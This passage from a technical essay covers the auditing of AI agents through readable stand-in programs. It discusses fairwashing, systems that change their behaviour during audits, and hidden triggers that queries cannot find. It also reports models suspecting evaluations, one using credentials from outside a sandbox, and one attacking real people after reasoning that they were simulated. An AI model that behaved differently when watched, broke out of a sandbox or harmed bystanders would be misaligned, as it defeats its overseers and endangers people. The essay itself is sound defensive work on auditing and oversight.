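Blüml and colleagues write that altering the environment is the only way to show explicitly that such agents rely on shortcuts. Translating a tiny network exactly into a program could also show this, but altering the environment is sound advice for the networks they tested. Their method still needs someone to choose the alterations.

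### Readable stand-ins that mislead

All of these errors can happen when everyone involved is honest, but a company that wants to pass an audit can also deliberately choose a program that makes its agent look better than it is. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) named this practice. The paper studied models that make decisions about people rather than policies that control agents, but in both cases the auditor must judge a black box by a readable imitation of it.

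They measured unfairness as the difference between two groups in the share of people who get a particular prediction. One of their models predicted from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and its rates for men and women differed by 13 percentage points. Another used the Florida records behind the COMPAS dispute to predict reoffending, and its rates differed by 17 points between racial groups. For each model, the researchers generated up to 600 short rule lists that imitated it. They kept those with at most half of its unfairness, and from these chose the one that matched it best:

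| | Model's unfairness | Rule list's unfairness | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| Reoffending | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

An auditor should reject the reoffending list because it gets a quarter of the cases wrong. The income list is more worrying because, in the researchers' ranking of features by importance, gender came second for the original model and last for the list.

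They also produced explanations of the income model's decisions about individual people. For every rejected woman they considered, they found a rule list that also rejected her but showed no unfairness among people similar to her. An explanation of a single decision is therefore even easier to choose selectively than one of the whole model.

A short calculation shows why high agreement is weak protection. To shrink the difference between two groups, the program only has to change some of the answers for the smaller group:

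minimum disagreement = reduction in the difference × share of the smaller group

If a third of the people are women, a list can reduce the difference from 13 points to 5.8 by disagreeing on only 2.4% of cases (0.072 × 1/3). The income list disagreed on 9.2%, partly because it also had to be short. The same arithmetic applies to agents. Suppose a delivery robot gives way to 95% of adults and 80% of children, and children make up 5% of the people it meets. A program that treated both groups alike could still match 99.25% of the robot's choices.

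The 2019 rule lists matched slightly less well on new people, which suggested that an auditor might expose a flattering program by testing it on fresh cases. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) tested this on four datasets and four types of model. The imitations were less than half as unfair as the models they copied, but agreed with them on more than 92% of cases for income, 96% for bank marketing, 81% for reoffending and 90% for credit card defaults. The results were similar for people whose data was not used to fit the imitations. An imitation of one model often matched other models too. For example, one that agreed with a neural network on 95% of cases agreed with three other models on 93% to 95%.

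The credit models' rates differed by only 2 or 3 points between men and women, so halving the difference hides little. The income models had differences of 16 or 17 points, so halving them hides much more. A program that rejects every customer also has no unfairness by this measure, yet it will match a bank's model 95% of the time if that model rejects 95% of customers.

Aïvodji and colleagues suggest finding the lowest and highest unfairness among all programs that match the model about equally well. The range was wide for the income model and narrower for the reoffending model, so it is easier to find a program that makes the income model look fairer than it is. An auditor of agents can do something similar by fitting one program without the suspect feature, as in the earlier check, and another that uses the feature as much as possible. If both match the agent equally well, only an intervention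 test can show whether the agent uses the feature.

The auditor can also compare how closely the program agrees with the policy across groups or situations. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) reports that large differences in agreement between groups can suggest fairwashing, but that any imperfect imitation will show some differences and nobody can rule out fairwashing completely. A survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), reports that detecting one family of manipulations is NP-hard, so there is very probably no efficient method that works in every case, though particular cases may still be easy to detect.

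A developer who supplies only a readable program and an agreement score gives very little evidence about how the agent behaves. The simplest protection is for auditors to fit the program themselves, with their own feature list and recordings. Honest auditors can still end up with a misleading program if they choose among several trees by reward, as VIPER and INTERPRETER do.

### Different behaviour during the audit

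Fitting the program independently doesn't help if the system behaves differently while the auditor is recording it. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) points out that regulators currently have to notify online platforms before an audit, so a platform could switch to a more lenient content-moderation model for the audit and switch back afterwards. The paper proposes checking the platform's answers against labelled data the auditor already has.

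*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) checks a platform's answers against other evidence. On the income data, it detected three kinds of manipulation 57%, 70% and 80% of the time, so it missed between 20% and 43% of cases, depending on the kind. An auditor could similarly compare a robot's behaviour during an audit with recordings made before the audit was announced, provided the robot faced comparable situations in both.

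A single policy can also contain unusual behaviour that depends on a very specific condition. Suppose the policy receives 40 yes-or-no features and misbehaves for exactly one combination of them. There are 2⁴⁰ combinations, about 1.1 trillion. If the auditor knows nothing about which one matters, the chance of finding it with k different queries is

k / 2⁴⁰

An auditor who makes a million queries has less than a one-in-a-million chance of finding the combination that exposes the flaw. Choosing each query based on the previous answers doesn't help, because every answer looks normal until the auditor finds that combination. A better method of fitting the program doesn't help either, because two policies that give the same answers to all the auditor's queries produce identical data.

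This is a worst case. Networks usually treat similar states alike, so an accidental fault tends to affect a whole region of states, which targeted sampling or adversarial search has some chance of reaching. A deliberately hidden fault may not affect a whole region.

Looking inside the network avoids the limit on queries, because the auditor can examine how it would process states nobody has tried. For a very small network, an exact translation lists every case. In larger networks, researchers can look for internal signals that accompany suspicious behaviour, but they have to know roughly what to look for, and failing to find a signal doesn't prove there is none.

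### Agents that suspect a test

A language-model agent can change its behaviour in a test without its developer's help, because the text of a session often contains clues that it is a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests new models before their release, including an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), this version considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

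This affects state machines and other programs fitted to test runs. If the agent suspects a test in nearly every recorded run, that suspicion hardly varies in the data, like the position of a coin that always lies on square 5. The program may then describe the agent's behaviour in tests very accurately but be wrong about its behaviour in ordinary use, and testing it on more runs of the same kind would not reveal the error.

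The 96% figure doesn't measure how often the model behaved differently, but Anthropic has published a measure that comes closer. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviewed transcripts of Anthropic's own tests, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readings connected awareness of the test to a concrete choice. This happened in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. cheema points out that Anthropic gives little indication of whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

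A model that suspects it is being tested could behave better or worse than it would in ordinary use. In one set of tests, Anthropic put Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it away from other systems. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios, as reported in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The rate in ordinary use would be higher if the model holds back when it suspects a test, and lower if it is less careful because it thinks nothing is real. Anthropic says the model's suspicions make its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

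In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise auditors to treat bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They studied an incident from one of AISI's security tests, in which an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. When they recreated the situation in simulations, the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people.

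An auditor should therefore investigate any harmful step in a program extracted from test runs, whatever the agent believed at the time. The absence of harmful steps is weak evidence that the agent avoids them in ordinary use.

Comparing the few unsuspicious runs with the rest does not reliably solve the problem. If the agent voices suspicion of a test in 96% of 1,000 runs, only 40 unsuspicious runs remain, and a behaviour that occurs in 5% of such runs has a 13% chance of appearing in none of them. Those 40 runs probably also involve different tasks from the rest, and an agent may suspect a test without showing it in its text.

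The auditor can do better by recording real sessions, where users permit it, and comparing how often the agent takes each step in them and in tests. Suppose the agent skips an identity check in 1% of test sessions and 3% of real ones. The auditor would need about 760 sessions of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting this difference. Restarting copies of real sessions in a simulator gives the auditor more control, but the agent may notice the copying. Either way, the auditor finds nothing until the agent is in use, when it may be too late to prevent a rare harmful action.

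Reading the model's internal state, as Anthropic did, can help before release, but it is not a complete answer because a score depends on both the tools and the judge. Reading only the agent's visible reasoning is becoming less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that help monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

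### Fitting errors that look like flaws

Auditors look for rules that make no sense for the task, but errors in fitting the program to the agent often produce such rules too. Suppose a program has 200 rules, of which 190 are sound, 4 show real faults in the agent and 6 are fitting errors. Then 97% of the rules describe the agent correctly, but if an auditor flags the ten strange ones, six will be false alarms.

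The errors can arise because a leaf rests on only a few records, a missing feature makes another variable look important, or the fitting chooses the wrong one of two correlated variables. Kohler and colleagues also found that extraction was noisy, and the resulting trees performed badly, when the original network had not finished learning. Even a perfect score doesn't exclude such errors, as the oscillating paddle in toy Pong showed.

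To check a strange rule, the auditor should first look up the recorded states that reached its leaf and see what the agent did. If the agent took a different action in most of them, the rule is wrong. If it took the same action, the auditor should generate perhaps 200 new, realistic states that meet the rule's conditions and query the original agent in each. They should be states where a sensible policy would do something else. The results might look like this:

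| Agent follows the rule in | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 190 of 200 states | The agent has the fault | Run an intervention test to find the cue |
| 30 of 200 states | The rule is too broad | Refit on these states to find the missing condition |
| 0 of 200 states | Fitting error | Add these states to the data and refit |

In the middle result, the rule as written is wrong about 85% of the time, but the agent still does something strange in 30 states, so an auditor who dismissed the rule as a false alarm would miss a real fault.

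Zero out of 200 doesn't prove that the agent never follows the rule. An agent that followed it in 1.5% of such states would still have about a 5% chance of showing no examples. The test can also mislead if the agent has a memory and the auditor gives it a state without the events that led there. For a language-model agent, a fault that disappears in the repeat may have been a fitting error, or the agent may have recognised the repeat as a test. Replaying the complete original session with as few changes as possible supplies the missing events and makes the agent less likely to recognise the test.

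### Which flaws an audit is likely to find

The ratings below are judgements based on the cases above, none of which measured detection rates across all these kinds of flaw. They assume that the auditor fits a small program to ordinary recordings and checks every suspicious rule on the original agent.

| Flaw | Rating | Best way to improve the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on a wrong cue that is on the feature list and often varies separately from the right one | Likely found | Intervention test on that cue |
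| Reversed comparison or odd threshold that affects many states | Likely found | Query the agent on both sides of the threshold |
| Same action or fixed sequence of actions regardless of the situation | Likely found | Count the actions and vary the start |
| Common habit that earns reward but defeats the purpose of the task | Sometimes found | Watch the recordings with the designer's purpose in mind |
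| Reliance on a wrong cue that nearly always moves with the right one | Sometimes found | Extract several programs and separate the cues in the game |
| Exception that affects about one state in 10,000 | Sometimes found | Larger program and a balanced study of disagreements |
| Failure after a long series of sensible-looking moves | Sometimes found | Solver, then a run of the original agent |
| Fault that depends on earlier events | Sometimes found | State machine whose states record those events |
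| Fault that depends on a feature missing from the list | Likely missed | Inspect disagreements and extend the list |
| Fault in a condition that occurs once in a million steps | Likely missed | Targeted sampling |
| Fault in conditions that never occurred in the recordings | Likely missed | Altered environments and adversarial search |
| Behaviour that differs between tests and ordinary use | Likely missed | Records of ordinary use and internal readings |
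| Deliberately hidden behaviour with a very specific trigger | Likely missed | Looking inside the network |
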